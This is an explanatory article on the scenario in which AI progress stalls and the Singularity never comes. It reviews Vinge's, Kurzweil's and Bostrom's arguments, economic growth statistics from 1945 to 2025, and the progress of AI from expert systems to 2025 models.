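# The stagnation scenario: AI progress stalls and the Singularity never arrives

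## What is the scenario in which AI progress stalls?

The stagnation scenario is a possible future where artificial intelligence (AI) stops improving before it transforms the world. Technology in general changes little, daily life goes on much as before, and the event that some futurists call the Singularity never happens. In this scenario, 2025 is much like 1985, but with better gadgets. Someone who fell asleep in 1985 and woke up in 2025 would have to learn how to use a phone, but would recognise the houses, the cars, the schools and most of the jobs.

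The stagnation scenario is the opposite of a forecast in which machines become more intelligent than people within a few decades and human history as we know it ends. Much of its vocabulary comes from that forecast.

### The Singularity and its dates

In mathematics, a function has a singularity where it breaks down, often because its value grows without limit, as 1/(T − t) does when the time t approaches the date T. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about accelerating technical progress. This progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

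In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the remark but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and wrote that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He named four ways to get there: computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. His first printed piece on the subject was a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

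Vinge argues that unpredictability follows from intelligence. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection. People can try out an action in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at a much higher speed would accelerate progress again, and it could work on designing better minds. Each generation would then need less time to build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine", which he called the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it stayed under their control. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a later talk (Vinge, 2007), defines the Singularity more briefly as people creating, or becoming, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect, after which events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

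Other writers define the Singularity differently. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind these debates, cites a count of nine overlapping theories of it. The best-known alternative to Vinge's definition comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines the Singularity as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. A world with superhuman machines but no brain implants would meet Vinge's definition but not Kurzweil's.

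The dates differ too. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil recalled on the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he predicted computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer that can do basically anything a human can do, by the same year. He puts the Singularity itself at around 2045, when, in TIME's account of his view, people merge with AI through links between brain and computer and become much smarter. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article. At the end of 2026, Vinge's thirty years have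 passed, but the end of his range and both of Kurzweil's dates are still ahead.

### Three claims in one scenario

The stagnation scenario combines three claims: that AI stalls, that technology as a whole stagnates, and that the Singularity never comes. Each can be true while the other two are false.

AI could keep getting better while housing and transport stand still. Software that drafts a contract in seconds does not build houses or make airliners faster. Cities take generations to replace their houses and railways, while a software company can replace its product overnight. *A Medium Scenario*, a forecast on an online forum, describes a mild case of this. In it, AI systems can write all the code for a project if someone can break it into hour-long tasks that are easy to describe, but this has basically no effect on ordinary people.

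The complaint that technology has stagnated does not depend on any view of AI. The economist Robert Gordon, as summarised by Scientific American, argues that all the key technologies of modern life were in place by 1970, including sanitation, electricity, mechanised agriculture, highways, air travel and telecommunications. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that modern medicine protected him as an infant in 1981 almost as much as it protected his son in 2025. Both are describing the recent past, so they could be right even if AI were about to surpass people.

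AI could also stall while other technologies advance. Suppose that nobody ever improves on the best AI system of 2026. Solar panels could still get cheaper, and doctors could still get new vaccines. That AI system could itself spread for decades through offices, schools and courts that had not used it before, a process economists call diffusion. The story *Slopworld 2035* imagines an extreme case, in which AI stays dumber than the people who built it but still disempowers and destroys humanity because of hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism.

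Technology could also progress for a century without a Singularity, as it did in the twentieth. Scientific American points out that change was so fast that the life of one man, the aviator Charles Lindbergh, could connect Orville Wright, who flew the first powered aeroplane, with Neil Armstrong, who led the first Moon landing. No superhuman mind contributed to that progress. Another hundred years at that pace would refute the claim of general stagnation, but the people who predicted the Singularity would still be wrong.

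Even a permanent stall in AI would not rule out the Singularity as Vinge defines it, because one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence relies on biology. If all technology stopped for good, no route would remain, but a stagnation of twenty or fifty years would only delay the Singularity.

### Stall, slowdown, pause and winter

Whether AI has stalled depends on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A model loses this label as better ones appear, so a frontier model of 2023 was no longer one in 2026. Smaller and cheaper models can keep improving during a stall because they are still catching up with the frontier.

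Benchmarks are one of two common ways to see where the frontier is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and with people. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer measures progress, so flat scores on it don't show that progress has stalled.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Researchers time people on tasks of many lengths, run the system on the same tasks, and estimate the length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

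By these measures, AI progress has stalled if the best systems stay at roughly the same capability for years. A few quiet months between releases do not count. Progress has slowed if capability still rises, but clearly more slowly than before. Even a severe slowdown, unlike a stall, can bring large gains. If time horizons double every six months, they grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) in five years. If the doubling time stretches to a year, they grow 32-fold (2⁵), so a system that began with one-hour tasks would still reach tasks that take a person 32 hours, or most of a working week.

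In a deliberate pause, developers or governments hold back progress that is technically possible. This can look exactly like a stall to the public, who see only the systems that companies release. But whoever ordered a pause can lift it, and a rival can ignore it. Vinge thought that banning work toward superhuman intelligence was futile, because every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. By contrast, nobody can end a stall just by deciding to, because researchers have to find a new method or more of whatever has run short.

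An AI winter is a period in which disappointment with AI leads to deep cuts in funding and interest. The term usually refers to the mid-1970s and the years around 1990. It describes the level of funding and interest rather than the capability of AI systems. Cuts may follow a stall in progress or help cause one, but a few researchers may still make slow progress during a winter on small budgets. Investors may also keep funding AI for some time after the best systems stop improving, in the hope that the next one will be better.

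### "Never" and "not yet"

The claim that the Singularity will never arrive is the most important part of the scenario and the hardest to support. A missed date shows only that the date was wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but computers went on improving. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. His prediction failed, but his law of acceleration wasn't about thinking machines, so its failure is very little evidence about whether anyone can build them.

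A long run of missed dates is a reason for suspicion. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which is proverbially always twenty years away. Vinge acknowledged a similar complaint in 1993, citing the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He added a range of 2005 to 2030 so that nobody could accuse him of making a prediction whose date keeps moving.

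The comparison with fusion fits the field as a whole better than it fits Kurzweil. His predicted date of 2029 was thirty years away when he announced it and is about three years away now. Because the date is fixed, it will be obvious if the prediction fails.

How much would such a failure prove? Take a person who gives a 50% chance to a Singularity by 2045, 30% to a later one and 20% to none at all. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works with any others. If 2045 passes without a Singularity, the first possibility drops out and the other two share the whole probability in the same proportion as before, 30 to 20. The chance of "never" doubles, from 20% to 40%. That is a large change of mind, and "later" is still the better bet at 60%. A person who had given "never" only 1% at the start would end up at 2%. (Both calculations leave aside whatever else that person might learn by 2045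 about why the forecast failed.)

The claim that the Singularity will never arrive requires more than an interruption in progress. Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's two conditions for a posthuman future, that current trends in technology continue indefinitely and that superintelligence is technically feasible. A stall breaks the first condition, but the trend could later resume. Barring a collapse of civilisation, ruling out the Singularity permanently would take something like the failure of the second condition. Vinge held a similar view, writing in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because competition leaves nobody free to abstain. His 2007 talk explored several futures without a Singularity, but he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

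## How did writers on the Singularity picture a future without it?

Vinge himself wrote some of the most detailed accounts of a future without the Singularity. In his 1993 essay, he conceded that "maybe it won't happen at all" and imagined what symptoms people would see in that case. He mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against thinking machines, and then discussed hardware.

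The supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on machine intelligence in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than a brain, but not on how much computing power it would need. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

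If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 20 years, and a ten-billionfold increase takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years. Closing the larger gap would therefore have required hardware to keep improving until about 2058. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, or if Penrose or Searle was right, the Singularity might never come. In that case, he expected hardware to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because each new generation of chips would be too complex for people to design and no machine intelligence would exist to take over the work. The world would have very powerful computers and impressive signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up".

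He expected people to see this as a golden age, although it would also be an end of progress. He compared it with the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*. Stent had acknowledged that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to invalidate his projections. Both men therefore expected progress to end without superhuman minds, although they disagreed about whether to expect such minds.

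### Legacy software forever

Vinge (2005) returned to the subject in a talk to USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. He told them not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Governments have since taken a similar approach to AI in 2030.

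Three of his four scenarios depend on what happens to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In "The Machines Stop", this exponential growth collapses. Chips fail everywhere, perhaps after an attack with an electromagnetic pulse, and a civilisation that has put them into everything has no alternative. In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off. If growth continues for long enough, the result is the Singularity. The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", requires only a few more years of better hardware, along with some spectacular and malignant improvements in software.

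"Legacy Software Forever" comes closest to the stagnation scenario. Vinge gave two possible causes. The people who design hardware might run out of inventiveness, or the people who write software might find that they can't manage complexity above a certain limit. He put the second idea into a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, H:

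E = k log H

Suppose hardware doubles every T years, so that H = H₀ · 2^(t/T). Then E = k log H₀ + (k log 2 / T) · t, which is a straight line. Each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount to what the software can do. Ten doublings make the hardware about a thousand times as powerful but improve the software by only ten equal steps.

Vinge had already proposed this law in 1998, when he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had always been obvious that the Singularity could not happen. He didn't claim the law was true, and he admitted he had no measure of "effectiveness". Even if the law held, it would not stop progress, since software would keep improving as long as hardware did. To describe a stall, he also needed a reason for hardware to stop improving.

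### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge described a future without the Singularity in a 2007 talk to an audience interested in long-term thinking. He supposed that people never work out how to "do the software", and called the early years of that future the "Age of Failed Dreams".

In this future, software engineers still write the software. Organisations start ever larger projects to exploit increasingly powerful hardware, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Some of the worst failures come from attempts to automate a whole system. For example, a bug in fully automatic air traffic control could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide.

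After enough failures, customers stop asking for more advanced hardware because nobody can use it well. Manufacturers slow their plans for better chips, and Moore's Law fails, even though there may be no physical barrier in sight. Materials science research also stagnates, partly because researchers no longer get new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest.

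Without the Singularity, people have extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment and very large databases, but no software that can use them properly. Most people are not surprised that strong AI has failed to appear. Other inventions that might have depended on it, such as general assemblers (machines that could build almost anything from molecules), don't appear either. By 2040, nerds in old people's homes are asking where the Singularity is.

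This stall starts with a failure of software and spreads through the market, so a physicist studying the limits of chips could fail to see it coming. It would also be easier to reverse than a stall caused by physics, because a software breakthrough would give customers a reason to buy better hardware again.

### The symptoms in 2026

In his 1998 comments, Vinge suggested watching how people build their largest systems to tell early on which future is coming. If they still treat the work as engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turn to non-deterministic methods that resemble biology, he wrote, the Singularity is probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He considered spectacular software failures an unreliable sign, because some will happen even on the way to the Singularity.

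This went much as he said it would if the Singularity were coming. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Developers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and the same question can get a different answer each time. (He called the suggestion "more-than-usually-errant speculation", and a biological method can reach a ceiling too.) His 2007 symptoms of a failed Singularity give a more mixed result:

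| Symptom | Grade in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software remains the work of software engineers | Not borne out | Developers train the leading AI systems, which now write code themselves, although people still direct much of the work. |
| Projects that exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Not borne out | Language models became more capable as developers used more computing power to train them. |
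| Some projects fail so badly that their owners walk away | Borne out | In 2011, for example, the British government announced that it would dismantle its health service's national computing programme. |
| Attempts at total automation fail spectacularly | Undecided | People still direct air traffic, so nobody has tried Vinge's own example. |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls | Not borne out | AI companies buy advanced chips in enormous quantities. |
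| Moore's Law fails without a physical barrier | Not borne out | Components now shrink more slowly, but small dimensions and high costs are the main obstacles. |
| Materials research stagnates, partly for lack of new computers | Undecided | New computers keep coming, but the field could slow down for other reasons. |
| Simple, regular hardware is the last to stagnate | Undecided | Hardware as a whole is still improving, so the order is not yet known. |
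| Nobody has software to exploit the largest databases | Not borne out | Language models learn from huge collections of text. |
| Strong AI and general assemblers fail to appear | Undecided | Nobody has built a general assembler, and experts disagree about how close strong AI is. |

The one symptom that came true, the failure of software projects, is weak evidence for stagnation because large organisations abandon computing projects whether or not AI is advancing. By 2007, Vinge could already point to failures at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the American tax service.

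The five symptoms that did not come true shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence against stagnation, because the success of neural networks explains most of them. Neural networks gave people software that could use more hardware, which kept up the demand for chips, and they put large collections of text to use. The first step in Vinge's chain of events therefore didn't happen, but AI could still stall for another reason. Part of his chain could also still happen, since demand for chips would fall much as he described if customers decided that AI systems weren't worth their cost.

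In 2005, Vinge forecast that large, simple structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits would keep improving after other hardware had levelled off. Something similar happened with processors. Their clock speeds, which had risen rapidly for decades, largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, while chips made of many small, similar units kept improving. Developers now use such chips to train neural networks.

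Grades like these can go out of date quickly. In 2013, twenty years after Vinge's essay, a contribution to the website Edge found no sign that the Singularity was coming: "All the symptoms are absent." It said that self-aware machines were no closer than in the 1960s and that Google was too commercial to finance such work. The next year Google bought DeepMind, a laboratory that was trying to build general AI.

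### Three futures after the failure

The rest of Vinge's 2007 talk was about what happens to humanity if the Singularity doesn't come. He cited "Edelson's Law", according to which the number of important insights that nobody is having grows exponentially, because human minds can't keep up with new knowledge. Slower progress might bring some relief by letting people begin to catch up. But environmental damage and weapons of mass destruction would remain, and he thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse.

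In his talk, Vinge drew three possible paths on a graph of technological power against population, covering tens of thousands of years into the past and the future. In one, "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into a nuclear standoff like the Cold War's "mutually assured destruction", and one "bad afternoon" the standoff fails. According to the summary of the talk, humanity then blasts itself back to the Stone Age and dwindles to extinction.

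"The Golden Age" is the hopeful path, which Vinge said resembled Stent's vision. The population declines peacefully to around three billion, and education, hope and good communication bring everyone a high standard of living. He recommended research into longer lives for this future, since people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. The stagnation isn't permanent, because Vinge thought it reasonable that the species would become "something greater" after 20,000 or 50,000 years, even without a Singularity.

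The third path is "The Wheel of Time", in which disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation and people rebuild it. The most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from the ruins. Vinge considered this the most probable of the three paths, although he thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He mainly advised building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not wipe out humanity. To make this possible, he wanted the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold.

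### Other pictures of the end of progress

The 1998 comments came from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a symposium for which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to write about Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Stent was invited but did not contribute.

The futurist Anders Sandberg distinguished several meanings of "singularity", including an "inflexion point" where the curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. The standard example of such an S-curve is the logistic function, P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling. Early on, it looks exponential, with growth at a rate close to r. At the inflexion point t₀, progress has reached half of the ceiling and its percentage growth rate has fallen to r/2, but the gain per year is at its highest. People living at that moment could easily believe that a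 Singularity was close, which is one reason forecasters look for indicators that could help them distinguish a coming stall from a coming breakthrough.

The science-fiction writer David Brin saw three options: a singularity or some other shift to a more knowledgeable society, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages the exploration leading to the other two. The retreat is a choice, so it resembles a deliberate pause more than the Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge compared it with Stent's scenario but doubted that it would be calm. He expected civilisations to fall along the way, and found the prospect of 10,000 years of legacy software almost as intimidating as anything else under discussion.

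Nick Bostrom considered a world with advanced nanotechnology but no superintelligence. He expected very fast progress but no singularity, because complex machines would still be hard to design. Vinge agreed that there would be no singularity, but argued that tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. Hanson saw no reason to expect this, because although one person can handle only so much complexity, groups already run systems that none of their members fully understands.

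Much of the case for the Age of Failed Dreams depends on this disagreement. If the limit on complexity applies only to individuals, organisations can get around it by dividing up the work. Vinge would have to reply that dividing up the work creates its own complexity. The failed software projects on his list, all run by large organisations, are some evidence for this.

In *The Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling (2004) argued that people were already living in a world without the Singularity. He thought Vinge's glut of unabsorbed technical riches was a great description of the present. The world of 2004 was still intelligible, he said, and although computer networks had accelerated wildly, water networks had not. He also complained that the Singularity had "no business model". That objection has aged badly, since AI is now a large business, but the contrast between computer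 and water networks is as easy to see in 2026 as it was in 2004.

### Could a plateau last?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) made the most systematic argument against permanent stagnation. He sorted the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He used "posthuman" to describe a condition in which technological or economic development has radically changed human life, for example by greatly extending it. People could reach that condition gradually or through a Singularity, so an argument against a plateau is not necessarily an argument for a Singularity.

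Bostrom described two versions of the plateau. In the first, the world stays close to its present level. He found this implausible because humanity would have reached its final condition just when change was exceptionally fast. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. In the second version, technology advances well beyond the present level but stops short of the posthuman one. This avoids the coincidence in timing, but something would still have to stop technological progress.

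Bostrom examined three possible causes. He ruled out the laws of physics, which seem to allow a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty is more plausible, but a long series of hard steps would merely delay progress as long as people could manage each one. Progress would stop for good only if every route depended on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. The failed software projects Vinge described are roughly this kind of barrier. But biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI would all have to run into one, which Bostrom thought unlikely.

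The remaining cause is that humanity decides to stop. Every country and every underground group would have to abide by the decision for tens of thousands of years.

A plateau is also less likely to survive over longer periods. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation has a 1% chance in each century of leaving the plateau, either upwards or through extinction. The chance that it is still there after n centuries is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 10,000 years and about 0.004% after 100,000. If the chance of leaving is smaller, the decline takes longer, but a plateau can last forever only if that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. At 1% per century, the plateau has a 99% chance of surviving the first century, so this argument gives almost no reason to doubt a stall of a few decades.

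Bostrom wrote that a plateau might last if a very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance and population control, chose to keep things as they were. But he doubted that this would really count as a plateau, because control on that scale might change human life so much that the result would be posthuman.

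## Did the world of 2025 look like a slightly improved 1985?

Now that 2025 is over, we can check the claim that it would be 1985 with better gadgets against statistics. The claim is roughly right about American houses, roads and aeroplanes, but wrong about computers and communications. It is badly wrong about China, where the average person was close to twenty times richer in 2025 than in 1985.

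### Forty years before and after 1985

Small differences in growth rates become large over 40 years because each year's growth adds to a bigger base. Anything that grows at an annual rate g ends up (1 + g)⁴⁰ times its original size, which is 1.5 times at 1% a year, 2.2 times at 2%, and 3.3 times at 3%.

The usual measure of average living standards is real GDP per head, the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Total American output rose from 43.5 in 1985 to 121.6 in 2025, on an index that sets 2017 at 100, according to *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The population rose from 238.5 million to 341.9 million, according to FRED's *Population* (2026). Output per head in 2025 was therefore 1.95 times its 1985 level, which means it grew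 1.7% a year, closer to the 2% case than the 1% case.

Output per head grew by almost the same proportion in the previous 40 years, doubling between 1945 and 1985 at 1.75% a year. But 1945 is a misleading place to start, because American factories were producing for the war, and output per head fell by 15% over the next two years. From 1947 to 1985 it grew by 2.3% a year. If growth had continued at that pace instead of slowing, output per head would have been 2.5 times as high in 2025 as in 1985, and about 27% higher than it actually was.

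Most of the slowdown in the growth of American GDP per head came after 2000. *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025) puts growth at 3.0% a year in 1961–70, between 2.0% and 2.2% in each of the next three decades, 0.8% in 2001–10 and 1.2% in 2011–20. Growth was weakest in the two decades when most people got broadband and smartphones. It rose to 2.5% a year in 2021–25, but part of that was a rebound from the pandemic.

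World GDP per head rose from about $6,200 in 1985 to $11,900 in 2024, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2026). That is growth of 1.7% a year, down from 2.1% in 1960–85. These figures are in constant 2015 dollars and do not adjust for differences in living costs, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026). A dollar buys more in India than in America, so growth in poor countries counts for less here than it would in a measure of what people can afford.

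GDP can also grow because people work longer or companies buy more machines. To isolate technical progress, economists use total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined inputs. In 2025, output in American private business outside farming rose by 2.6% and inputs by 1.7%, which left a productivity gain of 0.8% after rounding. This is only a rough measure of technical progress, because it also includes economies of scale and the movement of resources between industries.

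Productivity growth slowed well before 1985. According to tables the Federal Reserve published in 2017, innovation added 2.1 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1948–73, but only 0.5 in 1974–95. Its contribution recovered to 1.8 points in 1996–2003, then fell back to 0.5 in 2004–16. The San Francisco Fed (2015) found considerable evidence that the revival came from making and using information technology. Computers therefore produced a productivity boom, but it lasted only about eight years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025, enough to multiply it by 1.4 over the 38 years.

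| Measure | Around 1945 | 1985 | 2025 or latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US real GDP per head (1985 = 100) | 50 | 100 | 195 |
| World real GDP per head, in 2015 dollars | 3,700 (1960) | 6,200 | 11,900 (2024) |
| Annual growth of US total factor productivity | 2.1% (1948–73) | 0.5% (1974–95) | 1.0% (2019–25) |
| US life expectancy | 66 years | 75 years | 79 years (2024) |
| World life expectancy | about 46 years (1950) | low sixties | 73 years (2024) |
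| US energy use per head (1985 = 100) | about 67 (1949) | 100 | about 90 (2024) |
| Cruising speed of a typical airliner | about 300 km/h | about 900 km/h | about 900 km/h |
| Floor area of a typical new US house | about 90 m² (1950) | about 150 m² | about 200 m² (2024) |
| US road deaths per 100 million miles driven | 11 | 2.5 | 1.2 (2024) |
| Calculations per second for each dollar of a computer's price | 0.01 | 200 | 50 billion |
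| People online | none | almost none | about 6 billion |
| Share of the world's people in extreme poverty | more than half (1950) | more than 40% | about 10% |

The airliner and the house fit the stagnation scenario best. A new American car in 2025 has more than twice the horsepower of a 1985 model, and its occupants are much more likely to survive a crash, but it takes them to work at about the same speed. Lower energy use is harder to interpret because refrigerators and engines waste less, which is progress, but some heavy industry has also moved abroad.

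Computing in 2025 was on a different scale from computing in 1985. The Cray-2, a supercomputer of 1985, cost more than $10 million and could do almost 2 billion calculations a second. A graphics card of 2025 costs about $2,000 and can do about 100 trillion, although at lower precision. It is about 50,000 times as fast and costs about a five-thousandth as much, so speed per dollar improved about 250 million times, or 62% a year for 40 years.

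### Artificial intelligence in 1985

Companies that bought AI in 1985 mostly bought expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow field. A knowledge base held the rules, and an inference engine chose which ones to apply. Programmers spent months interviewing specialists to turn their knowledge into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this".

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules and worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism responsible, it looked for rules whose conclusions named an organism, then checked whether their conditions were true. If no other rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer. Each rule also had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, and MYCIN combined these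 numbers to rank the possibilities.

Expert systems worked well within their fields. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated MYCIN's advice acceptable 65% of the time, while five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. But MYCIN never entered routine use, and it could not advise on problems outside its field, such as a broken leg. The best-known commercial system, XCON, checked Digital Equipment Corporation's orders to make sure the parts of each computer fitted together. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, but employees had to keep rewriting the rules as the products changed.

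Medical diagnosis allows a fairly direct comparison between the 1980s and 2025, because the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published difficult cases for about a century. In 1982 Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers reported testing INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, on 19 of these cases, which contained 43 diagnoses. The program found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35.

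In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 cases from the same series. Their system ran on o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and had to ask for the patient's history and order tests step by step. In its most accurate configuration, it solved 85.5% of the cases. A group of experienced physicians solved about 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet, unlike in normal practice. The two studies also scored diagnoses differently, and some of the published cases may have been in the model's training data. Even so, o3 had a much wider range of abilities. Myers and his colleagues spent about a decade giving INTERNIST-1 its knowledge of several hundred diseases, and it could only diagnose, while o3 could also write software, translate Portuguese and explain a tax form.

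Machines improved as much at other tasks. In June 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and beat them all. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat any human player. In 1985 an experimental American military vehicle steered itself along a road at walking pace. In 2025 Waymo carried paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Mathematical software of the 1980s could solve equations but could not read a competition problem written in ordinary English. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

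The AI of 2025 was more than a slight improvement on the AI of 1985. It required a change of method, from hand-written rules to neural networks. But a person who never used these systems could have lived through most of the change without noticing it.

### The case for stagnation

In his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the United States had grown quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit" and had then run out of it. Settlers had taken large amounts of cheap, fertile land. Schools had educated millions of clever children whose parents had little schooling: in 1900 about one young American in sixteen finished high school, and by the late 1960s about four in five did. Companies had spent decades turning a few powerful discoveries, such as electricity and the combustion engine, into products. None of this could happen again on the same scale. The high school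 graduation rate, for example, could rise by only about 20 more percentage points.

Cowen relied mainly on median family income, the level that half of families exceed, rather than the average. The median roughly doubled in real terms between 1947 and 1973 and has grown much more slowly since. Median household income in the US rose by about a third between 1985 and 2024, or 0.8% a year. That is below even the 1% case, although households have become smaller and the figure leaves out most benefits in kind, such as health insurance. Cowen thought the internet was a real innovation, but that it gave people cheap enjoyment instead of jobs and income. He also expected the stagnation to end eventually.

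Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) gives the fullest historical version of the argument. Gordon calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a "special century". In 1870 a typical American household carried in its water and fuel, lit its rooms with flames and relied on horses for local transport. By 1970 it had running water, electric light, central heating, a car and a television. In 1940 nearly half of American homes lacked complete plumbing, meaning hot and cold piped water, a flush toilet and a bath or shower. In 1980 fewer than 3% lacked it. Gordon argues that these improvements could happen only once.

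Gordon illustrates the difference with a thought experiment, first published in 2012, in which people choose between two options. With option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and all the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with internet access, but nothing invented since. With option B, they keep those electronics and everything from the following decade, including Facebook and the iPad, but give up running water and indoor toilets, so they must carry water into the house and walk to an outhouse on rainy nights. Gordon reported that his audiences chose option A without much hesitation.

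The experiment shows that people value plumbing more than a decade of electronics, but not that progress has slowed. Most people would also give up plumbing before farming, which is some 10,000 years older, but that doesn't mean the century that spread plumbing was stagnant. People value the necessities they already have above almost any addition to them, so later inventions will usually lose such a comparison. A fairer test would compare what each period added for people who already had everything from the period before.

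Gordon's forecast is easier to check than his thought experiment. He projected that American output per head would grow by only 0.8% a year between 2015 and 2040, because education was no longer improving quickly, the population was ageing, and inequality and public debt would hold incomes back. It grew by 1.8% a year between 2015 and 2025. Fifteen years of the forecast remain, and two or three weak years could lower the average, but so far he has been too pessimistic.

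deBoer brings the argument up to 2026. He imagines moving a person from 1926 to 1976, who would find the world nearly unrecognisable, and another from 1976 to 2026, who would find it "quite familiar" after a short period of adjustment. He notes that American households spent about half of their budgets on food in 1870 and about 15% in 1970, and that workplace deaths fell by more than 80% over the same century. He considers the smartphone a refinement of things that already existed. When the iPhone appeared, the telephone was more than 130 years old, portable televisions had been on sale since the 1950s, and email was a descendant of the telegram.

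His main argument against AI's importance is that software doesn't change the physical world. Language models produce text, images, music and computer programs, and people already had more of these than they could use. The shortages that matter to him are in housing, energy, public transport and cancer treatment. "No algorithm has ever laid a water pipe," he writes. He accepts that AI has helped with protein structures and the search for drugs, but sees no demonstrated route from there to ending disease.

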